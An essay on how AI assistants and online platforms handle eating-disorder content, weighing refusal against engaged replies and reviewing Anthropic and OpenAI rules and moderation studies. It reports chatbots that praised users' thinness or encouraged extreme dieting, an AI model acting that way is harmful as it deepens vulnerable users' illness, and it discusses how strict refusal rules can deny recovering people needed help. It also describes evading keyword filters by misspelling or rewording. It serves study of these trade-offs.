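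Arguments about autonomy often conflate two questions: whether others may stop a person from doing something, and whether someone else must help the person do it. Decision-making capacity matters most to the first question. A man may have every right to smoke, but his friends may still decline to buy his cigarettes. Similarly, a dietitian can refuse to write a starvation diet for a patient whose capacity nobody doubts.

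The English courts also treat other people's willingness to act as separate from the question of what is best for the patient. In a 2016 case that Butler-Cole and colleagues include, the option of feeding a woman under sedation for up to six months was only theoretical because no doctor would offer it. When Patricia's family asked for forced feeding, a specialist agency refused to restrain her because of the danger to her, and a lawyer for the local health board told the Court of Protection that it therefore could not choose that option. In both cases the court could choose only from what professionals were prepared to do.

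Compulsion needs a very strong justification because it overrides a person's control of their own body. An assistant that declines to write a meal plan leaves the user free to look up recipes and decide what to eat, so its reason for declining can be more modest. Doubt about a person's capacity may be a good enough reason not to plan their diet, even though it would be a poor reason to feed them by force. The argument that the information is easy to find online also supports declining, because a refusal then does the user little harm.

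Supporters of answering can reply that an AI company differs from a friend or a dietitian. A patient can find another dietitian, but a few companies make the leading assistants, and OpenAI expects AI to become a foundational technology like basic internet infrastructure. If they all adopted the same rule, adults could find a whole subject closed to them. This is a strong argument for keeping any refusal narrow, but a weaker one for writing this particular plan, since a narrow refusal would leave the rest of the subject open.

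Suppose the user in the example is 30, knows that the target weight is dangerous and has wanted to reach it for years. If this person has the capacity to make decisions about food, the assistant shouldn't tell them that they don't know what they want, but it may still decline to write the menus because the plan would be dangerous. If they lack that capacity, respect for their choice is not a good reason to write the plan. The assistant can therefore decline without working out whether they have capacity.

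The case for answering is much stronger when the request is less extreme. The same user might ask which cheap vegetarian dishes are rich in iron. Another adult might want to fast for a day for religious reasons, or to lose a little weight faster than a doctor would advise. These people are making an unwise decision at worst, and an assistant would need a better reason than disapproval to refuse them.

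## The case for engaging with the person and withholding the details

People who favour an engaged reply agree with supporters of refusal that the assistant should not write the meal plan, but they think it should also respond to the person, for instance by asking why the target weight matters so much and offering help that doesn't involve dieting. A bare refusal gives someone who is ambivalent about recovery nothing to respond to, but a question might let them talk about the part of them that is tired of the illness.

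### What fifteen experts worry about

For *From Symptoms to Systems*, Winecoff and Klyman (2025) interviewed 15 specialists about how generative AI might harm people who have an eating disorder or are vulnerable to one. Winecoff works at the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American civil society organisation, and used to research eating disorders. Klyman researches AI policy at Stanford University. They recruited interviewees from among people they knew, then through referrals. Most were psychologists who treat or study eating disorders. The others included a psychiatrist, a dietitian, an activist and two people who had worked at Graphika, a company that analyses online networks.

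Each interview lasted 30 to 60 minutes and covered patients' use of AI and the kinds of exchange the expert considered risky. Some of the experts knew little about AI, so the interviewers explained it or asked about social media instead. Winecoff and Klyman sorted the answers into seven categories of risk and sent a draft to the experts for correction. The categories are:

- generalised health advice, such as a standard "healthy" diet plan (Brittany Matheson, who teaches at Stanford's medical school, pointed out that a doughnut may be a poor breakfast for someone with diabetes but the healthiest choice for someone with anorexia)
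- encouragement of disordered behaviours, such as tips for dangerously fast weight loss
- help with concealment, such as advice on keeping weight loss from a parent
- thinspiration, such as an idealised picture of a body with the user's own hair colour and ethnicity
- reinforcement of negative beliefs, such as agreeing with a user who feels like a failure
- excessive focus on the body, such as a relaxation exercise that directs attention to the stomach
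- narrow views of who gets ill, such as pictures that show only thin, young, white women

People who assume that only thin people have eating disorders may advise a larger person who has one to lose weight. The activist Sharon Maxwell said that this kind of advice had left her undiagnosed and untreated for 19 years.

The meal plan in the running example would encourage disordered behaviour. A moderate weight-loss plan would count as generalised advice, but Winecoff and Klyman accept that the same information can be harmless for one user and worsen another's illness. That is a reason to consider who is asking as well as what they ask for.

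Winecoff and Klyman's study drew on experts rather than people with lived experience of an eating disorder, partly because talking about risky exchanges might itself do harm. They also didn't test AI systems systematically, so their categories describe what specialists fear without measuring how often it happens. They didn't study possible benefits, although some of the experts brought these up. A chatbot might help someone recognise early symptoms, or explore the idea of getting help before they tell a doctor or a relative, but it can't do either if it only refuses.

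### The concern behind a question

Suppose a patient asks her therapist why her meal plan requires so much food. The therapist could explain how much energy a body uses, but the patient may have an answer to every point, and the session would turn into a debate about food. Savannah Erwin, a psychologist at the University of North Carolina, told Winecoff and Klyman that clinicians avoid "getting into a logical argument with the illogical nature of an eating disorder". A clinician might instead say that the patient sounds unsure how to nourish herself, and ask what nourishing herself would mean to her.

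Winecoff and Klyman present this as ordinary clinical practice, but they quote only Erwin on it and don't report how many of the others agreed. The practice does fit two established ideas in therapy.

One approach is to speak of the illness as separate from the person. Matheson, for example, often tells patients that their illness will not be happy with them as long as they are alive. A therapist who talks this way can oppose the food restriction while staying on the patient's side. This suits patients who already feel some distance from the disorder, but those who have lost any sense of themselves apart from it may feel that the therapist is dismissing what they want. An assistant that has read only one message can't reliably tell which of the user's wishes come from an illness.

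The other is motivational interviewing, a counselling method that the psychologists William Miller and Stephen Rollnick first developed for people with drinking problems. The counsellor assumes that the person partly wants to change and partly doesn't. If the counsellor argues for change, the person tends to defend the behaviour and may become more attached to it. So the counsellor asks open questions, listens for any reasons the person gives for wanting to change, and repeats them back. Someone who mentions being too tired to see friends, for instance, might say more about those friends after hearing the remark repeated.

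The lesson for an assistant is not to bargain. If it objects to the food limit and proposes a slightly higher one, the user can make a counter-offer, and the two end up designing a diet together. A question about what has been happening lately is harder to turn into a diet. Motivational interviewing takes time and skill, and a user may send one message and never come back, but an assistant can still adopt its conversational style without providing the treatment.

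### Anthropic's instruction, clause by clause

In April 2026, Anthropic added a passage to Claude's system prompt that puts this approach in writing. Willison quotes it in full. It is two sentences long but settles several practical matters.

Claude should act when a user "shows signs of disordered eating", even if the user hasn't disclosed an illness and the signs don't amount to a diagnosis. A target weight below the healthy range combined with a severe food limit would surely count. Anthropic does not list the signs, so Claude has to judge what counts.

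Claude should then withhold "precise nutrition, diet, or exercise guidance", by which Anthropic means specific numbers, targets and step-by-step plans. Claude can still discuss food in general terms, such as by saying that restriction affects mood and concentration, or that lentils are a good source of iron. A week of menus is a step-by-step plan, so Claude should not write one. A single recipe is a less clear case, because it contains quantities but is hardly diet guidance.

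The restriction applies "anywhere else in the conversation", so if the user drops the dangerous parameters and asks for a week of ordinary dinners, Claude could suggest some dishes but should not plan the week. This is presumably because a person who was unwell two messages ago is still unwell. But if Claude misreads one remark, a healthy user can't get precise advice for the rest of the conversation.

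The second sentence covers numbers Claude might offer out of concern. A well-meaning reply could state the healthy weight range for the user's height, or how much food a body needs, to show how dangerous the plan is. Anthropic rules this out because such details "could trigger or encourage disordered tendencies". The word "could" makes this a precaution, and the passage cites no research.

Several experts whom Winecoff and Klyman interviewed gave reasons to think the precaution is sensible. An anonymous psychologist said that people with anorexia may treat information about a normal diet as a set of rules. Cheri Levinson of the University of Louisville said that black-and-white thinking makes it hard for patients to question advice that sounds authoritative. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft of Washington University in St. Louis said that a chatbot's answer might match the guidelines for the general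 population and still be "wrong for this population". Patients also tend to lower their goal weight as they lose weight, so they may not keep to a healthier goal for long.

Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) still contained the instruction in November, with "user" changed to "person". Under the same prompt, Claude should not help with unhealthy eating even if the person requests it, and should not diagnose anyone. When someone is in distress, Claude should put their wellbeing ahead of finishing the task. It should refer people who need support with an eating disorder to the helpline of the National Alliance for Eating Disorders, an American charity, because the National Eating Disorders Association's helpline has closed. The restriction on diet advice is an exception in a generally permissive set of rules, in which Anthropic tells Claude to help by default, treat people as capable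 adults and respect their ability to make informed decisions.

Anthropic went further in September with its guidance for another model, Claude Fable 5.1. The model should not name a diagnosis that the person hasn't disclosed or make up a psychological explanation for why they restrict, binge or purge, such as a trauma they never mentioned. It may reflect back what the person has said and ask what connections they see. This limit on engagement is useful because a confident but mistaken theory about someone's childhood could drive them away just as a refusal could.

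### OpenAI's rules for teenagers

OpenAI has taken a similar approach for users under 18. In November 2025 it published a teen safety blueprint recommending that AI companies keep their systems from encouraging harmful body ideals among minors, as Axios' *OpenAI unveils blueprint for teen AI safety standards* (2025) reports. In December it added principles for users aged 13 to 17 to its rules for ChatGPT, after showing a draft to the American Psychological Association.

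OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) commits ChatGPT to putting teenagers' safety first even when this conflicts with other goals, encouraging offline relationships and trusted sources of help, treating teenagers neither as small children nor as adults, and being open about what they can expect. It lists body image and disordered eating among the topics that call for extra care. When a conversation turns to one of these topics, ChatGPT should apply stronger safeguards, offer safer alternatives and encourage the teenager to seek support offline. If the danger is immediate, ChatGPT should urge them to contact emergency services or a crisis line.

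The two companies' rules would work differently for the meal plan. Anthropic's instruction depends on signs of illness, so it covers a 30-year-old and a 15-year-old alike. OpenAI's principles depend on age, but the company said it would treat users as under 18 when it was unsure, so some adults would also get the protection meant for teenagers. Anthropic is more specific about what to leave out of a reply. OpenAI's announcement doesn't list details to withhold, but it puts more weight on connecting a teenager with people who can help.

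In March 2026 OpenAI also released six safety policies for other developers, described in *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026). One covers "harmful body ideals and behaviors". A developer gives the policy to a classifier, a model that sorts content, to check whether a message or reply violates it. The classifier could flag the request for the meal plan, but the developer must still choose what the user sees next. If the developer only blocks the message, the user gets a refusal. OpenAI calls the policies a starting point and advises developers to combine them with thoughtful, age-appropriate responses.

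### A reply to the meal-plan request

An engaged reply to the user in the running example might read:

> I won't write this plan, because the target weight and the amount of food would be dangerous for anyone. I don't know what's behind the request. What has made reaching this weight feel important? You don't have to answer that to keep talking to me. Fainting, chest pain or an irregular heartbeat needs medical help straight away. If food or weight is on your mind more than you'd like, I can give you a helpline number or help you work out what to say to a doctor. I can also suggest a few cheap, quick vegetarian dinners, without counting anything.

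The reply declines in its first sentence, so the user knows immediately that they won't get the plan. Its reason concerns the plan and would apply to anyone, so it doesn't accuse the user of being ill. It also avoids repeating the user's figures or offering better ones. An assistant that wrote a healthier plan without saying so would deceive the user, who might follow it believing it met their target.

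The question is open-ended, and the assistant offers no theory of its own. If the user is only mistaken about what a healthy weight is, their answer can show that, and the assistant can suggest asking a doctor what weight would be right for them. A user who is ill may mention feeling out of control, or may say nothing. The assistant makes clear that answering is optional, because the user came for menus and didn't agree to counselling.

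The warning signs are the only specific health information in the reply. They don't help anyone lose weight, and a person who is already eating very little may need them urgently. The assistant states them instead of asking about symptoms, so the reply doesn't read like a medical questionnaire.

The assistant offers a helpline without using the words "eating disorder", since the user hasn't used them and may not think they apply. Some people will find help with what to say to a doctor easier to accept than a phone call to a stranger. If the user is 15, the assistant should also encourage them to talk to a parent or another adult they trust.

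The offer of dinner ideas responds to the ordinary parts of the request, which were the budget, the vegetarian food and the short recipes. A few ideas for normal meals show the user that the assistant will talk about food without helping them restrict it. These ideas are not a diet, though someone who thinks any food advice from a chatbot is risky might leave them out.

If the user then asks for a slightly larger food limit, the assistant should briefly decline again without negotiating. If the user says it is none of the assistant's business, the assistant should stop asking.

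### Evasive replies and missing figures

A reply like this can still feel evasive. Erwin's suggested response answers a question with another question, and a patient may accept that from a clinician she knows but resent it from software. People who favor answering adults would add that the user gets no more of the plan than from a refusal and also has to read a paragraph of concern. An assistant can reduce the irritation by declining openly and keeping the rest short, but it can't remove the irritation entirely because it still won't provide what the user wanted.

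Engagement can also go wrong in the other direction, when the assistant is too agreeable. Fitzsimmons-Craft described an early version of a chatbot that asked users to name something they appreciated about themselves and then praised whatever they wrote. Some users named visible signs of their own thinness, and the chatbot praised those too. Her team found the problem by reading real conversations and redesigned the chatbot. Richard Lopez, a psychologist at Worcester Polytechnic Institute, worried about an AI tool that mirrors a young person's stream of negative thoughts. He told Winecoff and Klyman that at that point the tool "should just stop working", which is closer to refusal, at least for those conversations. Anthropic addresses the same danger by telling Claude not to reflect a person's feelings in a way that amplifies them, but that rule is harder to follow than a rule to stop.

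The restriction on numbers has a more definite drawback for people in recovery. Suppose a woman has a meal plan from her dietitian and wants to replace one dinner with another of equal size. She needs a figure to do that, but if her messages show signs of disordered eating, a strict reading of Anthropic's instruction would prevent Claude from giving it. Supporters of the restriction can reply that the dietitian knows her medical history and should choose the replacement. As Patrisia Nikolaou, a clinical psychologist, told Winecoff and Klyman, the amount a person needs depends on their age, activity and health. In the meantime, Claude could help her write to the dietitian or encourage her to eat the dinner on the plan.

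That answer is weaker for someone who has no dietitian, or whose next appointment is a month away. Several of the experts said the shortage of specialists is getting worse. There is a case for letting an assistant help with swaps when the plan already contains enough food, since the result would do little physical harm even if no clinician had written the plan. This is a close call because the numbers might still reinforce a patient's rigid thinking about food, and a dietitian is still the better source if the patient has one.

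The experts disagreed about more ordinary requests, including whether weight-loss advice is ever more helpful than harmful. Winecoff and Klyman report this in a footnote but don't say how many took each side. The disagreement matters most for a user who wants to lose a moderate amount of weight and shows no sign of illness. Anthropic's instruction would let Claude help that user. Someone who believes weight-loss advice always does more harm than good would want a wider restriction, while someone who thinks it often helps would worry that Claude might misjudge people and deny them useful advice.

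### Long-standing anorexia and harm reduction

Harm reduction means making a dangerous behaviour less dangerous for people who can't or won't stop it. Needle exchanges for people who inject drugs are one example. Some clinicians take a similar approach with patients who have had anorexia for many years and have not recovered despite repeated treatment. They try to keep the patient medically stable and improve daily life, and they may agree with the patient on an amount of food that is too little for full recovery but safer than what the patient eats now.

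A supporter of this approach could object that an engaged reply fails these patients. Someone who has been ill for 20 years may have already answered every gentle question. If they are going to restrict anyway, specific information about a safer way to do it might protect them better than another invitation to talk. Erin McAweeney of Graphika similarly warned Winecoff and Klyman that when platforms remove all eating disorder content, they take away "really important harm reduction content as well".

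Anthropic allows Claude to give some harm-reduction advice about drugs. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, quotes the relevant paragraph from the Fable 5.1 prompt. Claude should tell people about dangerous interactions, the signs of an overdose and when to get help, and may refer them to three named harm-reduction websites. For disordered eating, the prompt includes a helpline but no source of harm-reduction advice.

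The difference is smaller than it looks, because Claude must withhold numbers in both cases, including doses for drug users. The instruction on disordered eating doesn't prevent Claude from listing the symptoms that need urgent care, and it would be reasonable for Anthropic to say so explicitly, as it does for drugs. A link to a harm-reduction website would be harder to provide, because pro-ana forums also offer advice to people who intend to keep restricting, and a person looking for safer limits could easily end up on one.

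Clinicians who agree on a low calorie intake with a long-term patient also weigh the patient, test their blood and change the agreement when their health gets worse. The safety of that intake depends on this monitoring. An assistant can't examine anyone, so if it gave the same number, it would be giving a diet plan without the protection. It can tell a person who has been ill for decades that some services offer care without insisting on full recovery, and help them ask a doctor for it.

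## Did blocking pro-ana content work?

Blocking achieves little if people who can't find pro-ana content in one place soon find it in another, and the same may be true of an assistant that declines to write a starvation diet. On social media, blocking particular search terms did little to stop people who already belonged to pro-ana communities. Removing whole forums and then their replacements probably did reduce the material on the service that removed them. Researchers have counted posts, searches and comments after a ban but have not followed the health of the people who wrote them, so we don't know whether the bans made anyone less ill.

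### Misspelled hashtags on Instagram

Instagram's 2012 restrictions on pro-ana hashtags did not stop users from posting the same pictures under slightly different spellings. Chancellor and colleagues (2016) studied how this happened, using 2.5 million Instagram posts from 2011 to 2014. They searched the posts for altered spellings of each restricted hashtag, then compared posts with the altered spellings to posts with the originals.

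The altered spellings multiplied after the restrictions and grew more complex. Participation in the pro-ana community and support for it were 15 to 30% higher among the groups that used them. Their posts also tended to be more severe, and the accompanying hashtags referred to self-harm more often. Chancellor and colleagues concluded that the community was thriving despite Instagram's efforts.

A list of forbidden words would fall behind because users can easily invent a new spelling, and others can copy it as soon as they see it on a post. The company has to notice the new spelling, check that it isn't an innocent word, and add it to the list. By then, the group may have switched to another.

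The study is good evidence that the restrictions failed to remove the community, but much weaker evidence that they made it worse. It had no unrestricted version of Instagram for comparison, and the service was growing quickly in those years, so some of the new spellings may have come from new users. People with a passing interest might also have given up when a search was blocked, while those deeply attached to the community learned the new spellings. Posts under those spellings would then be more severe and attract more engagement even if the restrictions had made nobody worse. The total amount of pro-ana content could even have been lower than it would have been without the restrictions.

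### Posts without hashtags

Gerrard found pro-ana accounts through their profiles and Tumblr's suggestions rather than by searching for hashtags. She read 1,612 posts from 74 public Instagram accounts and 1,000 from 50 Tumblr blogs. Only 779 of the 2,612 posts (29.8%) had a hashtag. The share was 34.8% on Instagram and 21.8% on Tumblr. A filter that checked only hashtags would have missed most of the posts she read.

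Members recognised one another by shared signs that outsiders tend to miss, and some also said they were not promoting anything. Gerrard took a long time to learn to read these signs and accepted that she might sometimes be wrong. A moderator with a few seconds for each post has little chance of doing better.

Gerrard thinks many users left out hashtags to avoid moderation. That is plausible, but she did not count hashtags before the 2012 restrictions, and plenty of people post without them for reasons unrelated to moderation.

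Her other finding, which is more damaging to the platforms, is that their recommendation systems brought her more pro-ana content even though she did not post anything, follow any user or like any post. After she browsed boards about eating disorders on Pinterest, the company emailed her suggestions almost every day. After she saved some posts on Instagram, its Explore page showed her similar ones. She had needed a careful method to find the first posts, but after that the material became "almost inescapable".

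Blocking a search did nothing for people whose feeds already contained the content. Gerrard suggests the blocks seem designed to protect newcomers, since someone who is merely curious has to start with a search. Her study can't show how many newcomers the blocks turned away, but it shows why counting posts by established members is a poor test of whether blocking works.

### Messages from the recovery side

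People can also respond to pro-ana content by answering it, though one early study suggests that this may backfire. *Pro-Anorexia and Pro-Recovery Photo Sharing* (Yom-Tov, Fernandez-Luque and colleagues, 2012) examined Flickr, a photo-sharing site used by both people who promoted anorexia and people who promoted recovery. Five researchers rated the users' attitudes and classified 319 as pro-anorexia and 172 as pro-recovery. The pro-recovery users commented on the other group's photographs and sometimes gave their own pictures the same tags, apparently so that people searching for thinspiration would see them.

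The researchers counted a user as having stopped if they posted no anorexia-related pictures for at least three months but kept posting other pictures. Among pro-anorexia users, 61% stopped when the comments came from their own side, after an average of 225 days, compared with 46% when the comments came from the pro-recovery side, after an average of 329 days. The researchers suspect that the pro-recovery comments made people who already felt isolated feel more isolated and more attached to the pro-anorexia community.

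Another possible explanation is that pro-recovery users commented mostly on the people who worried them most, who were the least likely to stop anyway. In a further analysis in the same study, pro-recovery comments in the previous 30 days were associated with slightly more pro-anorexia posting (coefficient 0.057, P < .05), but comments over a user's whole history were associated with less (-0.117, P < .05). A person who stops posting also has not necessarily started to recover. The study doesn't prove that the comments did harm, but it is a reason to be careful about lecturing people with eating disorders.

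Platforms more often redirect people to a charity or helpline than argue with them. Yom-Tov, Brunstein-Klomek and colleagues (2018) tested a version of this on Bing in *Inducing Behavioral Change in Seekers of Pro-Anorexia Content Using Internet Advertisements*. For about three weeks in 2016, some people who searched for pro-ana terms or for eating disorders saw an advertisement linking either to an official source of information, such as the National Eating Disorders Association, or to a pro-ana forum whose users, in an earlier study, had shown less harmful search behaviour than users of similar forums.

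The researchers then tracked people's searches. Searches for pro-ana content fell by 15.47% among the 1,676 people whose advertisement pointed to an official source, and by 34.0% among the 87 whose advertisement pointed to the forum. They rose by 57.12% in a comparison group of 10,000 people who saw neither advertisement. Searches for treatment, however, fell in the official-source group and rose in the other two.

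These results are a very poor basis for sending anyone to a pro-ana forum. The forum group was tiny, and the researchers acknowledge that its members may have stopped searching because they had found what they were looking for, though they think the rise in their searches for treatment makes this less likely. People clicked the advertisements only 217 times in 25,554 displays. Bing's advertising auction also influenced who saw them, so the comparison group may have differed from the start. Still, the fall in searches for treatment is a reason for companies not to assume that a link to an official source will lead people to seek help.

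### Twitter, Reddit and TikTok compared

The most favourable evidence for moderation comes from Lerman and colleagues, who compared 2.6 million posts on Twitter (now X) with 178,000 Reddit submissions and 14,000 TikTok videos. Twitter enforced its rules much less strictly than Reddit or TikTok. If moderation only moved content within a platform, all three platforms should have looked similar.

The researchers first mapped which hashtags people used together. On Twitter, hashtags that glorified anorexia formed a dense cluster with others that glorified self-harm and suicide. On TikTok, the eating disorder hashtags included more about recovery, which people often used alongside mainstream hashtags about body acceptance.

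The researchers then used software to sort the Twitter users into 402 clusters by how often they retweeted one another, and an AI model to summarise a sample of 200 posts from each cluster. In four of the ten largest clusters, members promoted eating disorders, mostly retweeted each other and had little contact with anyone else. Members of a fifth cluster also discussed eating disorders but criticised the other four as harmful. On Reddit, the researchers counted how often people in one forum mentioned another, and found that the eating disorder forums had many links to forums about mental health, fitness and weight loss.

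The isolation on Twitter could matter because people in an isolated cluster get sympathy almost entirely from others who also promote the illness, and hear little about recovery. On both Twitter and Reddit, people posted about sadness, fear and anger and got warmer replies, according to software that estimates emotions. Lerman and colleagues argue that this sympathy holds a group together whether or not the group is good for its members.

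Lerman and colleagues also describe Twitter as the most toxic of the three platforms, but their toxicity scores measure abusive language, not pro-ana content. Critics of the pro-anorexia clusters got high scores because they swore and insulted people. The hashtags and the isolated clusters are better evidence against Twitter.

Even that evidence doesn't prove that moderation made the difference. The three services attract different people and work differently. A map of users who share posts can't be directly compared with a map of forums that mention one another, and the researchers could make neither for TikTok. Their Reddit data begin in January 2019, after Reddit had banned its pro-anorexia forums, so they can't be used to measure what the ban changed.

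The way the researchers collected posts may also have favoured TikTok. They searched for known pro-ana terms and analysed the captions, not the videos. If TikTok's users had learned to avoid those terms, as Instagram's had, the search would have missed their posts and made TikTok appear to have less pro-ana content than it did. The researchers did find some misspelled hashtags on TikTok, mostly on videos about recovery. They also sampled what people posted, which can differ a great deal from what the app shows to someone who is ill.

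The comparison makes it more plausible that firm moderation can keep pro-ana groups from becoming large and closed. A study of the same platform before and after a change in its rules would be more convincing.

### Reddit's 2018 ban

On 15 November 2018 Reddit banned one of its largest eating disorder forums, which had about 32,000 subscribers, for content that encouraged physical harm. *Detrimental Effects of Online Pro–Eating Disorder Communities on Weight Loss* (Feldhege, Moessner and Bauer, 2021) uses data from the 15 months before the ban. Users could display their height, current weight and desired weight beside their names, and the researchers followed 1,170 who updated these details.

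On average, users lost weight while in the forum and lowered their target weight. More active users lost more, and even those who were already very thin lost some. The study cannot show that the forum caused this, because people who are determined to lose weight may post more. Users who were losing weight may also have been keener to update their details, and the researchers had to exclude the 4,101 of 5,372 users who had given only one set of figures. But the results are worrying enough that it would matter if the ban reduced people's involvement.

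New forums appeared almost immediately, and Reddit's administrators quickly removed most of them. One survived, possibly because it did not let users display their weights. Feldhege and colleagues doubt that this rule prevents harm and think it may only hide users' weight loss from administrators and researchers.

Some of the banned forum's discussion seems to have moved to the surviving forum. *Eating Disorders Subreddits*, an exploratory analysis on a researcher's website, compared the banned forum with three others, including the surviving one. Before the ban, words such as "treatment" and "recovery" were much more typical of those three. The analysis used a statistical model trained to tell the banned forum's posts from the rest. Applied to posts written after the ban, the model classified 11.94% of the surviving forum's posts as coming from the banned one (95% confidence interval 11.35%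 to 12.52%), compared with 7.93% (7.54% to 8.31%) and 3.80% (3.54% to 4.06%) for the other two.

On those figures, most of the surviving forum's posts did not resemble the banned forum's. But the exact amount of displacement is doubtful, because the analysis's reported overall accuracy of 97.80% on the later posts is hard to reconcile with these error rates. By the time of the analysis, the surviving forum had more than 80,000 members, making it larger than the one Reddit closed, though it had stricter rules.

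Better evidence about bans comes from Reddit's action against hateful forums. In 2015 it closed one that mocked fat people and another devoted to racism. *You Can't Stay Here* (2017) used methods designed to separate the effect of the bans from other changes at the time. Many users left Reddit, and those who stayed used much less hate speech, according to a summary in *Reddit Community Interventions and Cross-Platform Response* (2026). Attempts to set up replacement forums on Reddit were ineffective, according to the review of earlier research in *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (2020).

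Some groups moved to other websites instead. When a group of Donald Trump supporters and a misogynist group left Reddit for their own sites, fewer people took part, but some of the content became more extreme. Only some members of other banned groups moved to Voat, a rival forum site. The people who moved in these cases may have ended up in more extreme communities.

Banning a forum may lead a few of its users to a better one. *Does Content Moderation Lead Users Away from Fringe Movements?* (2025) examined a recovery forum for people trying to leave the "manosphere", a group of online communities hostile to women. After Reddit banned one manosphere forum, an estimated 46 more of its users than expected posted in the recovery forum, an increase of 94.6% (p = 0.001). After another ban, the increase was 21 people, or 22.8% (p = 0.006).

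The results for hateful forums may not apply to pro-ana communities. People with anorexia are still ill after they lose access to a forum, so they have a stronger reason to look for a replacement than members of a racist forum, who may lose some interest in its ideas.

### TikTok and displacement to other services

*Thigh gaps and filtered snaps* describes how pro-ana communities began on websites and discussion forums in the 1990s and later moved to more visual platforms. *TikTok and Eating Disorders* (Griffiths, Hondrogiannis and Brittain, 2026) reports that much of the harmful content once common on Instagram and Facebook is now on TikTok. Bans may have encouraged the move, but TikTok has also attracted huge numbers of young people who were never in a banned group, so the move alone is not evidence that moderation displaced anyone.

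Evidence on TikTok's block of "skinnytok" in June 2025 comes mostly from journalists. A year later, the Austrian newspaper Kurier reported that the trend was still spreading on social media and that Instagram had put a warning on an influencer's photograph. That same month, SBS News' *Suze makes a birthday cake for her daughter each year* (2026) described a new generation of influencers promoting extreme thinness to millions. These reports show that the trend survived the block, but not whether it would have grown faster without one.

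A search block probably does little on TikTok, because the app plays recommended videos as soon as it opens and many people see this content without searching. Griffiths and colleagues describe a study of more than a million videos from the feeds of consenting users. Users with eating disorders were only slightly more likely than others to "like" dieting videos or engage with them in other ways, but TikTok was much more likely to show them such videos. The researchers suspect that the difference comes from viewing time, a signal that the European Commission wants TikTok to stop using. Someone who is upset by a video but can't look away may therefore be shown more like it.

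Young people with a history of eating disorders similarly said in interviews that recovery videos sometimes led to more harmful ones. Much of the content that troubled them looked like ordinary fitness or wellness advice and had no pro-ana label for a filter to catch.

Some of this material has now moved into chatbots. In November 2024 the news site Futurism reported that Character.AI, a service where users create chatbot characters for others to talk to, hosted characters that encouraged extreme dieting. No one has established whether their users came from banned forums. But these characters could combine a diet plan, constant encouragement and a companion who shared the goal, which people once had to look for separately. A company that bans a forum from its service can't remove a character hosted by another company.

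### Why a ban may succeed where a word filter fails

The discouraging results from Instagram and the encouraging ones from Reddit are compatible because the companies did different things. Instagram made some words harder to search for, but users could get around the block with a new spelling. It left the community's members and their connections in place, and its recommendations continued to bring them together.

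When Reddit closed a forum, its members lost their meeting place, their old discussions and most of their audience at once. They could start another, but it had to be easy enough for former members to find, which made it easy for Reddit's administrators to find too. Closing forums only works if the company keeps looking for replacements. It is also harder on TikTok, where a recommendation system assembles much of the audience and there may be no forum to close. The nearest equivalent there would be to change what the system recommends.

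The effect also depends on whether the user is new to the community. Reddit sometimes quarantines a forum instead of banning it. *Reddit Community Interventions and Cross-Platform Response* reports that quarantines greatly reduced the number of new people joining but changed existing members' behaviour very little. That fits Gerrard's view of search blocks, and Yom-Tov and colleagues expected most measures against pro-ana content to have the same effect. They also cite an experiment in which a warning shown before a pro-ana website reduced people's exposure to it.

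Protecting newcomers is worthwhile even if established members carry on as before. Many newcomers are already ill, but a block could still keep them out of a community that might prolong the illness.

An AI assistant that only looked for forbidden words would repeat Instagram's mistake. A user who wanted a week of meals with far too little food could reword the request and get the plan. An assistant that considers what the plan would do to a person is harder to get around, because the amount of food is dangerous however the user describes it.

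A user whose request is declined could still try another assistant, a character chatbot or a pro-ana forum, and the company that declined would never know. The record of banned forums suggests that some people would do this and others would not bother. We can't estimate the proportions from that record for people with eating disorders, who may be unusually motivated to keep looking. The possibility that the user will go elsewhere is therefore a weak reason for an assistant to write the plan, but a good reason to care about what else the reply contains, since it may be the last thing the user reads before looking elsewhere.

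## What moderation cost people seeking support or recovery

When Instagram, Pinterest and Tumblr restricted pro-ana content in 2012, they said they would still allow posts that built community or offered support, as Gerrard recounts. But moderation has removed diaries of illness, advice on getting through a bad day, and a photograph of a woman who was trying to gain weight. The people who lost this content describe real distress, but nobody has measured how many there are or whether the losses made their illness worse.

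### Twenty people who lost posts, accounts or forums

Feuston, Taylor and Piper (2020) give the fullest account in *Conformity of Eating Disorders through Content Moderation*. They observed eating disorder communities online for two years, beginning with Instagram in November 2017, and collected 6,223 Instagram posts and 368 posts and threads from Reddit and Tumblr. They also interviewed 20 adults with past or present eating disorders who had lost content to moderation. The participants were aged 18 to 57, and 17 were women. Some were recovering, some were relapsing, and others had grown used to living with the disorder. They belonged to pro-ana, recovery and dieting communities, and did not need a diagnosis to take part.

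One participant, Dani, had kept a Tumblr blog about her eating disorder for about a year. She avoided features that would help strangers find it and didn't give anyone advice. An anonymous user told her to delete a post about body image but didn't say which one. She told them to block her instead. Soon afterwards, Tumblr closed her account for violating its terms. It invited her to appeal but never replied. Dani suspected the anonymous user but had no way to find out. She opened a new account, where she mostly reads and seldom comments, in case someone finds "a reason to make me disappear".

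Grace used Instagram to write about trying to be healthy and regain weight. Instagram removed a selfie because she looked too thin, which left her feeling ashamed and "unworthy to be seen". She was the only participant whose Instagram account was restored, and Instagram made her delete every post that broke its rules.

Andrea reread her old posts during recovery and could see that she was having fewer obsessive thoughts. She also relied on a Reddit forum's collection of advice, such as what to do when she felt unable to eat, until Reddit banned the forum in November 2018. Most participants kept no copies of their posts, so deleting an account erased years of writing.

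Participants often didn't know who had reported them or which rule they had broken. Marie felt she was being punished when she had done nothing wrong. After MyFitnessPal, a diet-tracking app, closed an account she had used for nearly ten years, she received a helpline number, which she took to mean "Now please go away".

Feuston and colleagues argue that moderation enforces one acceptable way of being ill by holding up recovery as the ideal and pushing out people who describe the uglier parts of an illness they still have. Anyone can report a post anonymously, so people censor themselves in case someone is watching. Andrea, for example, did not post a complaint about her body on a new forum. Morgan revived a Reddit forum, and hundreds of people were joining every few weeks. After Reddit quarantined it, new subscriptions stopped and members grew wary of talking.

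The 2018 ban also changed what members allowed one another to post. Moderators of a successor forum removed tips and closely monitored harm-reduction advice. Another participant, Christy, believed such advice had saved her teeth from much worse damage.

A platform could count some of this as success. Christy stopped posting thinspiration because she feared a ban, which spared other people from seeing it, although she kept collecting it for herself. Feuston and colleagues treat such changes as concealment forced on a stigmatised group, and argue that every account of mental illness by someone living with it deserves a hearing. They say much less about the people who read these accounts, though they quote one Tumblr user who was nervous that their way of expressing themselves would "mess up some other kid".

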